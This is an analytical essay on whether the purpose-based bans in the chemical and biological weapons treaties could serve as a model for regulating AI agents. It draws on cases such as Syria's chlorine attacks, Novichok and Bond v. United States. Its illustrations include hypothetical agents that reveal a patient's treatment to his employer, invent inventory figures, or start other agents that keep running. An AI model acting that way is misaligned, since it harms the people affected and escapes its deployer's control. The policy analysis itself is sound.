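# Chemical and biological weapons law as a model for regulating AI agents

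## Weapons that cannot be contained and AI agents that are hard to bound

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic chemicals. Biological weapons use living organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins, the poisons that organisms make. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban these weapons outright. Both treaties still allow states to keep toxic chemicals and dangerous microbes for medicine, industry, research or protection against attack, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

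An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines without a person approving each step. Companies already sell agents that write software, browse the web and handle office work, and armed forces are studying their use in intelligence, planning and logistics. The people who deploy an agent often cannot predict everything it will do. Several writers on AI and security have therefore looked to the chemical and biological weapons treaties as a model for regulating agents.

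Chemical and biological weapons law is attractive as a model for regulating AI agents partly because both the weapons and the agents are hard to control. *The Path of Most Resistance*, a paper on advanced AI from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has a table that gives the weapons' "mass, non-discriminatory effects" as the concern behind their treaties and also includes a row for autonomy. The model is also attractive because states banned the weapons without closing the laboratories and factories, which is roughly what people worried about AI agents would like to do. In October 2025 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the German foundation FES held an event on agentic AI for delegates to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament forum. FES's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) describes the organisers' worry that agents increase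 the risks to human oversight, accountability and compliance with international law, particularly when their actions escalate a conflict or when it is unclear who is behind them.

### How a weapon's effects escape its user

A rifle bullet does its harm where it lands, within a second or so of the shot. An attacker using gas chooses where to release it, but the wind then carries it, so a cloud meant for a trench can drift into a village or back over the troops who released it.

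Even the quantity released does not limit the harm from an infectious agent, because the organism multiplies in its victims and they pass it to other people. The attacker can choose, at most, who falls ill first.

A landmine stays where a soldier buried it and its blast is small, but the soldier can't control when it explodes or who sets it off. It may explode under a farmer ten years after the war ends. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they sense a person or object and explode with no further human decision. States recognized the problem as early as 1907, when they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them.

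Some chemical and biological weapons are not hard to contain, though. A nerve agent smeared on a door handle may harm one person, and anthrax rarely passes from one patient to another. The BWC and the CWC ban these weapons too. Uncontrollable effects help explain the horror of chemical and biological weapons, but neither treaty requires proof of such effects for a weapon to count as one.

### What the law of war says about uncontrollable effects

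The legal rule on effects that nobody can limit sits elsewhere, in international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central text on this point is Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The article, which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces, prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines them under three letters:

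- (a) attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective, as when soldiers shell a town at random;
- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at such an objective, for example a rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city;
- (c) attacks with a method or means "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

Letter (c), the relevant one for the comparison with AI, covers weapons that land exactly where they were aimed but then do harm beyond the target. For example, a shell full of plague bacteria could fall under (c) even if it landed in the middle of a barracks.

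The article does not specify how limited the effects must be, and the ICRC acknowledges this in its commentary on the matching rule of customary law (law that binds states through their consistent practice, whether or not they signed the treaty). According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, state practice points to weapons whose effects are "uncontrollable in time and space" and likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its example, from a US Air Force pamphlet, is biological weapons, whose effects the launcher cannot control even when aiming at a military target.

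Article 51(4) applies to particular attacks, so firing a precise missile blindly into a city is indiscriminate even though the missile is lawful in general. A separate rule bans weapons that are "indiscriminate by nature", meaning that their use would be indiscriminate in all normal or expected circumstances, however careful the user is. The ICRC has defined this category in slightly different ways. Its commentary on customary law derives the ban from Article 51(4)(b), which covers weapons that cannot be aimed, while its 2026 paper also includes weapons whose effects cannot be limited. The wider definition would cover a weapon because its software is unpredictable. The ICRC applies it this way in the 2026 paper, arguing that using an autonomous weapon amounts to "blind firing" if the user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do.

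All of this law binds only parties to an armed conflict, and it defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records by mistake in peacetime, the loss is a disaster for the hospital, but it is not an attack, and Article 51 does not apply.

### What an AI agent is made of

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applies four tests instead of choosing an existing definition: the system works with little oversight, breaks a high-level goal into smaller ones, changes things in its environment as well as conversing, and copes with vague instructions and new tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives a similar definition and also lists an agent's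 components.

Suppose a physiotherapist has to be away next Thursday and tells an agent to rearrange her appointments. The agent's model, a large language model like those behind chatbots, reads the request and works out the steps. Its goal is her instruction, together with any standing orders she gave it earlier. Its tools are her calendar and her e-mail. Its permissions allow it to change the calendar and write to patients in her name, but not to issue refunds. Its memory holds notes from earlier jobs, such as the fact that one patient can come only in the mornings. Its running time, the period over which it keeps acting, is several days, because it waits for patients to reply and deals with each answer as it comes in.

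IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person supervises it. The physiotherapist could reduce the agent's autonomy without changing its action-space by insisting on reading every e-mail first. She could also widen its action-space by letting it operate her whole computer. IMDA describes "computer use" agents of this sort, which can do nearly anything a person could do with a screen, mouse and keyboard.

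Behaviour is bounded when it stays within limits that the deployer set and could state in advance. An agent's behaviour is still unbounded if it happens to do nothing wrong but its deployer could not have said beforehand what it would refrain from doing. Permissions provide some bounds. A deployer can promise that an agent will issue no refunds if it has no means of issuing them, but she can promise much less about what its e-mails will say. The same gap shows in IMDA's advice that companies fix an agent's limits at the planning stage, then release it gradually and keep watching it, because they cannot foresee every risk.

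### Three ways an agent's effects outrun its user

The agent may misread the task. The physiotherapist says "Thursday", meaning next week, and the agent moves tomorrow's patients. It has used only the tools she gave it, for a purpose close to the one she had in mind. IMDA calls this semantic misalignment, an incorrect interpretation of what the user intended. In the first version of its framework, IMDA includes appointments on the wrong date among its examples of error and points out that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health.

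An agent may also understand the task and still take steps that nobody foresaw. When one patient does not answer, the agent finds his work address in old correspondence and writes to him there, which reveals to his employer that he is having treatment. The physiotherapist had not forbidden this because she had not thought of it. Sometimes the agent breaks an existing rule, for instance by going ahead without an approval that company policy requires.

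An AI agent's copies and outputs may persist after its task ends. If an agent e-mails patients the wrong date, its user can switch it off but cannot unsend the e-mails. If the patients have agents of their own, those may already have booked trains and cancelled meetings based on that date. IMDA gives a commercial example in which one agent invents an inventory figure and agents further down the supply chain order far too much stock, or too little. Agents can also start other agents, which may keep working if nobody remembers to stop them.

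Some of these cases resemble weapons more than others. Outputs that linger are rather like a mine left armed, and an agent that launches further agents is loosely like an infection. Misreading has no counterpart in chemistry, since a gas does not interpret anything. An agent's owner can also often revoke its password, a form of control that nobody has over a virus.

### Agents as weapons and civilian agents that do harm

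The harm discussed so far has been accidental. An agent can also be a weapon if someone builds, alters or deploys it to hurt an adversary. Examples include an agent that picks targets for a group of armed drones and one that a military unit sends to break into the control system of an enemy's power grid. The question about arms control depends mostly on distinguishing this case from the physiotherapist's.

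The established categories of weapon are already defined by intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a biological weapon in its glossary as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. A leak from a pesticide factory can kill as many people as a gas attack, but the factory is not considered a chemical weapon, and other law deals with the leak. A treaty that also worked by intent would readily cover the agent attacking the power grid. It is far less clear that it could cover the agent that wrote to the patient's employer, which is the kind most people will meet.

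The line is awkward because the software on either side of it may be identical. Jean-Marc Rickli and Tobias Knappe, in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, call the technology inherently dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and hostile ends. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls over AI weapons, an AI model becomes a weapon when someone intentionally develops, modifies or deploys it to produce military effects, not because of its architecture or the computing power used to train it. An inspector who examined only the program might therefore learn very little about whether it was a weapon.

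Some agents fit neither description. A commercial agent that a thief uses to empty bank accounts serves a hostile purpose outside war, and one that an army uses to order spare parts is not a weapon. The ICRC uses the term autonomous weapon system only for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. This excludes software that only advises a human commander, even if it is used close to the fighting.

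### Arms control and the three positions

Arms control consists of agreements by which states limit the weapons they may have, make, transfer and use. Treaties differ in how many of these activities they cover. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to the ICRC, the later Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) extended the ban to developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining and transferring such weapons, and required states to destroy the ones they had. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts only how states may use incendiary weapons. Treaties also differ in how parties verify compliance. Inspectors visit declared chemical plants under the CWC, but the BWC has no inspectorate.

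Supporters of the chemical and biological model want states to prohibit AI agents by purpose. Making, holding or using an agent for hostile ends would be illegal everywhere, civilian uses would stay legal, and an international body would verify compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concerns the computing power behind AI rather than agents specifically, but it cites the CWC and its inspectorate as a working example of control over materials that also have legitimate uses, even where production is easy to hide. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, cites the BWC as evidence that scientists' alarm and international cooperation can establish global norms against a dangerous technology, and suggests that alarm about autonomous military AI might do the same.

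Others think landmines and autonomous weapons are the better precedent and would regulate design and use. The ICRC's plan for autonomous weapons, often called the two-tier approach, would prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the targets, duration and area of use of the rest, and how they are supervised and switched off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) includes 2024 recommendations by Simmons-Edler and colleagues for a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans and for an agreed scale of autonomy. Both proposals concern weapons, but the same thinking applied to civilian agents would suggest expiry dates, narrow permissions and a reliable off switch.

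A third camp would keep AI agents out of arms control. One of its arguments is that AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses outside defence, which Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare to electricity and the internal combustion engine in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They do not belong to this camp, since they think states could regulate particular uses, but in a 2022 report for the think tank CNAS they judged an absolute ban on military AI probably infeasible. Another objection concerns verification. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares arms control regimes, rates AI as difficult to verify because outsiders can hardly observe software, although they can partly observe very large computing facilities. People in this camp may still want strict rules for agents, but through domestic law and duties on the companies that deploy them, which are the audience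 for Singapore's framework.

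## How the general purpose criterion works and how it has handled dual use

The proposal to prohibit AI agents by purpose is based on a rule that takes up a few lines of the BWC and a few more of the CWC. The two treaties word the rule differently, and governments have since argued over individual words in it.

### The clause in the Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the BWC, each state party promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items described in two paragraphs. Paragraph 1 covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protecting people or other peaceful purposes. Paragraph 2 covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war.

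The article contains no list of diseases, so whether a vial of anthrax bacteria is legal depends on whether its holder can justify having it. A state breaks paragraph 1 by holding an agent that it cannot justify, even if no one can show that it planned an attack. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, in his *Introductory Note* (2021) on the treaty for the UN's legal library, reads "never in any circumstances" as giving up the right to retaliate in kind. He adds that the phrase "hostile purposes", set beside "armed conflict", extends the ban to violence short of war.

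The treaty's text has gaps. It does not define peaceful purposes, although Article X mentions the prevention of disease. Article I does not list use among the forbidden activities, but the parties declared at later review conferences that any use without a peaceful justification violates it. Article I does not list research either, and the parties have not added it. A state may therefore study a dangerous microbe for years without breaking Article I, until the study becomes development. The treaty does not define when that happens.

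### The clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention

According to Perry Robinson's *The CWC Verification Regime* (1998), a briefing paper by a chemical weapons specialist at the University of Sussex, the CWC's negotiators copied the criterion from the BWC to give their own treaty enough scope. Article II(1) defines chemical weapons as any of the following, together or separately:

- (a) toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes;
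- (b) munitions and devices specifically designed to kill or injure by releasing such chemicals;
- (c) equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions and devices.

An empty gas shell is therefore a chemical weapon, and so is a drum of nerve agent.

Article II(2) of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on living processes. The definition sets no minimum toxicity, so it covers bleach and rat poison as well as sarin, and it applies regardless of where or how the chemical was made.

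What keeps bleach legal is Article II(9), which lists the permitted purposes:

- (a) peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- (b) protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, for example testing gas masks;
- (c) military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- (d) law enforcement, including the control of riots at home.

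The CWC treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the convention permits. The BWC has a similar structure, but its test is justification rather than intention. An outsider can judge a justification by comparing what a laboratory holds with what its work requires. Outsiders cannot observe intention directly, which is largely why the CWC also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the permitted purpose.

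### One chemical and three owners

In practice the two clauses come down to four questions:

1. Is the item a toxic chemical, a precursor, a biological agent or a toxin?
2. What does its owner actually keep it for?
3. Do the type and the quantity fit that purpose?
4. Who has to justify the holding, and to whom?

Chlorine is a good test case for the general purpose criterion because water companies use it in bulk and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War.

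A city's water utility keeps many tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Chlorine is toxic, but the stock is legal because disinfection is a peaceful purpose and the quantity is consistent with it. Anyone who knows how much water the utility treats can estimate how much chlorine it needs. If the utility held ten times as much as it could ever use, disinfection would no longer explain the quantity, and the government could reasonably ask what the rest was for.

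A defence laboratory keeps two small cylinders of chlorine to test gas mask filters. Protection is a permitted purpose and two cylinders are about the right amount, but forty tonnes would be too much. The type of chemical must also suit the purpose. The laboratory might justify a few grams of a nerve agent for testing filters, but a water utility could not justify any.

An army may legally own the same cylinders as the utility to purify water for its soldiers. The cylinders become chemical weapons when the army decides to drop them on a village, even though the gas inside is the same and no one has loaded a helicopter yet. If the manager of the water utility agrees to supply that operation, the cylinders she sets aside for it also become weapons while they are still in her warehouse.

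The example also shows that quantity is much better evidence of purpose for some chemicals than for others. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for a tonne of nerve agent, but a water utility has more chlorine than a small attack would require, so an inspector who counted the cylinders would not detect a plan to divert six of them. Quantity is even less informative for software, because programs are so easy to copy. Anyone applying the criterion to AI agents would need a substitute for quantity, perhaps the number of running copies or the permissions each one holds.

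The answer to the fourth question depends on the treaty. Under the CWC, a chemical company answers to its National Authority, an office each state must set up, and the state answers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the treaty's inspections. Perry Robinson thinks the negotiators were wise to put national offices in the middle, since companies already trusted their own governments with trade secrets. The BWC has no such chain of accountability. A state that suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes.

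Domestic law can be stricter than either treaty's enforcement procedures. In 2001, the US Congress made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. Prosecutors can bring that charge without proving that the defendant meant to attack anyone.

### Why the drafters chose purposes over a list

An earlier ban shows how a narrow definition can fail. In 1899 a group of states meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915 German troops opened thousands of chlorine cylinders and let the wind carry the gas towards the French lines. Because the troops had not used projectiles, German officials could argue that Germany had not broken the agreement.

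Perry Robinson points out that a list of forbidden chemicals could not have covered agents that armies had already developed in secret, poisons that nobody had yet discovered, or known poisons that a new manufacturing method made practical. The purpose test covers all of these from the start, without an amendment.

A list of banned substances would also have prohibited too much. Besides chlorine, Perry Robinson mentions phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Industry uses large amounts of both, and they were among the first military poison gases. Doctors use botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, as a medicine. A treaty that banned such substances by name would have shut down a good part of the chemical and pharmaceutical industries, and no industrial country would have signed it.

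The drafters gave up ease of checking. A customs officer can compare a label with a list but can't see what a substance is for. For the BWC, the drafters more or less accepted this. They had separated biological from chemical weapons in 1971 because talks on both together had stalled, and the United States and the Soviet bloc then submitted identical drafts within the same session. The treaty has fifteen articles and, by Tuzmukhamedov's comparison, is barely half as long as one article of the CWC. The CWC's negotiators, however, wanted inspections, which require knowing where to send inspectors. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and still held big stocks.

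### What the Schedules do

The CWC also lists chemicals, in the three Schedules of its Annex on Chemicals. The Schedules rank chemicals roughly by the risk they pose to the treaty's aims and by how much industry needs them, and they determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. Under a parenthesis in Article II(2), quoted in *The Science of Chemical Weapons* (2024), the Schedules identify toxic chemicals "for the application of verification measures". *Looking Ahead Adapting Verification* (2024) warns against reading them as a complete list of chemical weapons, because the ban in Article II covers any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose.

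The table below follows Perry Robinson's summary of the controls, with a last row for toxic chemicals that fall outside all of them.

| Category | Examples | Limit on amount | Regular declarations | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, saxitoxin | One tonne per state, all types together | Detailed | Strictest, with monitoring instruments |
| Schedule 2 | The incapacitant BZ | Whatever a permitted purpose requires | National totals for production, use and trade | Yes, above a threshold |
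| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Whatever a permitted purpose requires | National totals for production and trade | Yes, but lighter |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Much of ordinary industry | Whatever a permitted purpose requires | Plant by plant | Selected plants |
| Other toxic chemicals | Chlorine | Whatever a permitted purpose requires | None | None |

The same ban applies to every row, but there is less checking from top to bottom. For unscheduled chemicals, Article VI(2) requires each state to take the "necessary measures" to restrict them to permitted purposes, but lets the state decide what those measures are. A year after the treaty took effect, Perry Robinson could not tell from the public record how far most National Authorities had accepted this duty. Britain's had expressly accepted it, while some important states had not even passed the laws their National Authorities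 needed.

With a two-part design like this, officials may come to treat the list as the whole ban and forget that the criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. *Looking Ahead Adapting Verification* acknowledges that OPCW inspectors and laboratories concentrate on scheduled chemicals, and a ministry with a small staff will probably do the same.

### Chlorine in Syria and the Novichok agents

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. It declared its stockpile, and by the summer of 2014 foreign ships had carried the declared chemicals out of the country. Syria did not have to declare its chlorine, which was not listed in the treaty's schedules and had many civilian uses.

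Reports of chlorine attacks began that spring, while the ships were still loading. Witnesses described helicopters dropping barrels and cylinders on opposition-held towns. An OPCW mission concluded in September 2014 that someone had used chlorine as a weapon "systematically and repeatedly", and a joint UN and OPCW inquiry later held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. In 2023 OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom they could name.

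The criterion worked well as law. In March 2015 the Security Council condemned the use of "any toxic chemical, such as chlorine, as a weapon", with no vote against. Syria and Russia disputed the evidence and accused the opposition of staging attacks, but they did not argue that chlorine was permitted because it was not on the Schedules, a defence that a list-based treaty would have made possible.

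The criterion did much less to stop the attacks or to identify who was behind them. Investigators could learn nothing useful from counting Syria's chlorine, so they had to work from craters, cylinders, flight records and victims' symptoms. Such work is slow whatever the chemical. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government welcomed a report that had just attributed a 2016 attack on the town of Kafr Zita to the Assad government, which had fallen in December 2024.

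The Novichok agents are a clearer success for the criterion. Soviet chemists developed these nerve agents late in the Cold War, and the CWC's negotiators did not list them in the Schedules. In March 2018 somebody smeared one on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The poison was easy to classify as a chemical weapon, even though it was not in the Schedules, because assassination is not a permitted purpose for a toxic chemical.

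In November 2019 the parties agreed to add the agents to Schedule 1 under four new entries, the first change to the Schedules since the treaty began. It took effect in June 2020. The listing brought the agents under Schedule 1's ceiling on quantity and its restrictions on production and trade, but otherwise made nothing newly illegal. Laboratories that make these agents for protective research must now declare it, which gives inspectors something to ask about.

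Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled two of the newly listed groups but was not in the Schedules. The Schedules were already out of date again, but the ban still covered the agent.

### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre

Law enforcement has caused more difficulty than any other purpose the CWC permits. The exemption exists partly because police forces wanted to keep tear gas. The CWC classes tear gas and similar irritants as riot control agents and forbids their use "as a method of warfare". The treaty therefore allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use it on an enemy trench.

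Soldiers still use chemical agents in war despite the ban. MP-IDSA's *CB News* (2025), a press digest from an Indian defence institute, reports a joint finding by Dutch and German intelligence that Russian troops in Ukraine now routinely use tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Ukraine asked the OPCW to investigate in July 2025. The ban at least clearly applies in such a case, because there is a front line and the people in the trench are enemy soldiers.

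It was unclear how the general purpose criterion applied to the Moscow theatre siege of October 2002, when about forty armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage. After three days, Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the ventilation system to knock everyone out, then stormed the building. Some 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the aerosol. The Russian health minister said it was based on a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but the government did not fully identify the mixture.

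There was a case for calling this law enforcement, since the people in the theatre were on Russian territory and ending a hostage-taking is ordinarily police work. Some lawyers argued that law enforcement "including" riot control must be wider than riot control, so police may use chemicals stronger than tear gas. States that execute prisoners by injection also had reason to prefer this wide reading. Critics pointed to the proviso that the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the purpose. A chemical that kills about one in six or seven of the people it is used to rescue arguably fails that test. Critics also worried that a government could develop and stockpile such agents for its police and have them ready for its army.

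The parties took nineteen years to reach a partial answer. In December 2021 they adopted an understanding that law enforcement, a purpose the treaty permits, does not include the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. The decision covers only aerosols and doesn't amend the treaty, and a state that voted no may argue that it never accepted this reading.

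Disputes over the criterion are usually about how far a permitted purpose extends, not whether the substance is toxic or who holds it. The government relying on that purpose has an interest in reading it broadly. A rule for AI agents that allowed "law enforcement" or "national security" without further detail would probably have the same problem.

### Defensive research that resembles a weapons programme

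In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biological defence projects. In one, the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to find out how well it worked. In another, a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, and run it with harmless bacteria. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to check whether the American vaccine still protected against it.

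The US government maintained that all three were defensive. There is a reasonable case that paragraph 1 of Article I permits the germ factory and the anthrax plan, because it names protective purposes as a justification, although the amounts would matter. The bomblet is harder to defend because paragraph 2, which covers delivery systems, has no exception for protection. What matters is what the device is designed to do, and a faithful copy of a Soviet germ bomb has the design of a germ bomb. The defence has to be that the designers of the copy meant it for a test chamber, so it was never "designed" for hostile use. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the tests were legal.

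If American intelligence had found another country doing the same work, it would very likely have reported an offensive programme, with good reason. A state learns most about defending itself against a weapon by making some of it, and from outside this work looks much the same whether it is meant for defence or attack. Partly to ease this suspicion, the BWC's parties have asked one another since 1991 for annual declarations of their biodefence programmes. But the declarations are voluntary in practice, and critics noted that the American ones had left these projects out.

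Tuzmukhamedov observes that the BWC does not ban defensive research and development, whether or not such work counts as peaceful. That is a fair reading, and it lets states do a good deal of work they describe as defensive. A government testing its networks against a hostile AI agent would want to build one, and would also argue that the work was defensive.

### A private quarrel before the Supreme Court

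The criterion proved too wide in the American case of *Bond v. United States*. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months she spread two toxic chemicals, one stolen from her employer and the other bought online, on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. The friend usually noticed the powder, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb.

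Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon under the 1998 law that implements the CWC in the United States. That law copies the treaty's definition almost word for word. The chemicals were toxic, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose, so on a plain reading the charge was correct. A court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond in 2014, but the justices disagreed on the reason. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make local assaults federal chemical weapons crimes. He relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", and noted that on the government's reading the law would cover someone who poisoned a neighbour's goldfish. Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly covered what Bond had done, and that the Court should have held that Congress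 had no power to pass it.

Scalia was probably right that the statute's wording covered Bond's conduct. The criterion sets no minimum scale and does not mention war. Its drafters left both out on purpose, because terrorists and assassins use small amounts in peacetime. A threshold high enough to exclude Bond's conduct might also have excluded the attack in Salisbury. The drafters had little reason to worry about this breadth because treaties bind states, which have little interest in pursuing individuals over personal disputes. It became a problem when Congress copied the definition into the criminal code, where prosecutors could use it against individuals.

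A law that banned holding AI agents for any non-peaceful purpose would have the same problem. It would cover both a person who uses an agent to sabotage a power grid and a man who uses one to pester his ex-wife with messages. Legislators would have to add the limit that Roberts supplied, by specifying a scale of harm or a class of target.

### Chemicals that an AI system designs

A drug-discovery program designed to avoid toxic compounds can just as easily be used to find them. In 2022 researchers reported that they had reset a commercial model to do this and that it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known warfare agents. Some commentators have concluded from such results that the treaty is out of date. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, warns of lethal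 chemicals "beyond the scope of the CWC".

The warning is wrong about Article II. The definition of a toxic chemical applies regardless of origin or method of production, so it covers a molecule proposed by a computer just as it covers one a chemist found by accident. It covered Novichok agents for more than two decades before they were added to the Schedules. The warning is right about the Schedules, though, and the OPCW's own experts have focused their effort there.

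The OPCW ran a working group on AI throughout 2025, with fifteen members from laboratories, universities, the armed forces and the technology and chemical industries. Its task was to understand how AI affects the treaty and to identify the risks and opportunities for implementing it (OPCW slides, 2026). The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), gives no legal opinion on the general purpose criterion, and none of its sixteen recommendations proposes a new definition of a chemical weapon.

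The report does describe a growing gap between the scheduled chemicals and those that could be used as weapons. The group estimates that thousands of relatives of the known warfare agents may be as lethal and yet fall outside the current controls. It also expects AI planning tools to find ways of making known agents from unscheduled ingredients, and calls these routes potential "blind spots" in verification. It wants the OPCW to use the same tools first, to map the dangerous chemicals and suggest which ones to add to the Schedules. Even for the four entries that the parties added in 2020, the group notes, little public information is available to help inspectors choose the right detectors and protective equipment.

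On that evidence, the ban itself has held up well against AI, but checks on compliance have not. The report describes two other developments that make compliance harder to check. Customers can now order experiments over the internet from "cloud laboratories", where robots do the handling, so monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment reveals only part of the activity. Some companies also give the public access to synthesis-planning software without finding out who the users are. The report suggests that suppliers could verify a customer's identity and, where appropriate, the stated purpose.

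The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon leaves out software. A model that designs poisons is neither a toxic chemical nor a munition, and it is hard to describe it as equipment specifically designed for use with a munition. The treaty covers such a model only indirectly. Article I forbids states to develop chemical weapons or to help anyone else do so, and a government that used the model to choose a new agent for its army would arguably be developing a weapon before anyone had made the agent. Perry Robinson counted the ban on development among the duties that the treaty leaves to National Authorities, with no monitoring role for the OPCW.

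Bijl, Cürük and Ding's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, reaches a similar conclusion about biology. It argues that pathogens designed with AI remain biological agents, and that the BWC bans them when someone means them for hostile use. It also argues that the definition should stay as it is, and that the weak point is that nobody can prove intent.

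### Judging purpose from outside

Inspectors and investigators have always had to infer purpose from conduct, and the OPCW's working group proposes to do the same with users of AI tools. It recommends a list of warning signs for national authorities. They include the following:

- making or acquiring scheduled, toxic or closely related chemicals "without legitimate context";
- unusual patterns of questions to a synthesis-planning service;
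- anonymous access for sensitive questions;
- rapid work on new ingredients or intermediate products.

An official or a company could observe all of these signs without knowing what anyone intended. The first still has the old problem, because somebody has to decide which contexts are legitimate.

Bijl and colleagues go further and propose a scoring system for assessing laboratories and production plants under the BWC on four indicators. Technical risk covers dangerous agents that a facility cannot justify or cannot contain. Executive oversight covers its management, its training and whether it has a biosafety committee. Negligence covers missing safety plans, poor records and unvetted staff. Transparency covers whether the facility accepts audits and peer review and explains its aims. An assessor places the facility in one of four tiers on each indicator and may average the scores. Tier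 1 means a well-run, open facility, and Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could be grounds for a formal investigation.

Bijl and colleagues' central assumption is that intent "can be implied by the absence of critical biosafety and biosecurity measures". If a vaccine plant stored far more of a pathogen than its production needed, kept no risk assessments and turned auditors away, they would put it in a high tier and ask for an explanation, without trying to prove that it was making weapons. They hope that governments will find this easier to accept than a verdict of guilty or innocent, because a Tier 3 rating does not accuse anyone of building a weapon.

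The framework stays close to the treaty in one respect. "No justification" in Article I is already a test that an outsider can apply to types and quantities, and the framework asks for technical benchmarks, such as how much of a sample a given kind of research requires. With these benchmarks, step three of the test would depend much less on the holder's word.

In other respects the framework measures how carefully a laboratory is run, rather than whether it is making weapons. A poor university laboratory with sloppy records may score badly even if everyone there is working on cattle vaccines. A competent weapons programme could have excellent training, a biosafety committee and well-vetted staff, because people who handle dangerous germs in secret have strong reasons to be careful. Only its secrecy and its stocks would reveal it. Bijl and colleagues admit that their approach can blur accident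 and deliberate violation, and that safety standards and budgets differ widely between countries. They also expect trouble over sovereignty, industrial secrets and the definition of "negligence". The BWC has none of the auditors or procedures that the scheme would need.

Averaging the scores adds to the problem. A facility with perfect scores on oversight, negligence and transparency and the worst possible score on technical risk would average 1.75, which is closest to Tier 2, the tier for research that is probably peaceful but somewhat careless. Yet Article I forbids an unexplained stock of a dangerous agent, so a scheme closer to the treaty would let that one finding decide the rating.

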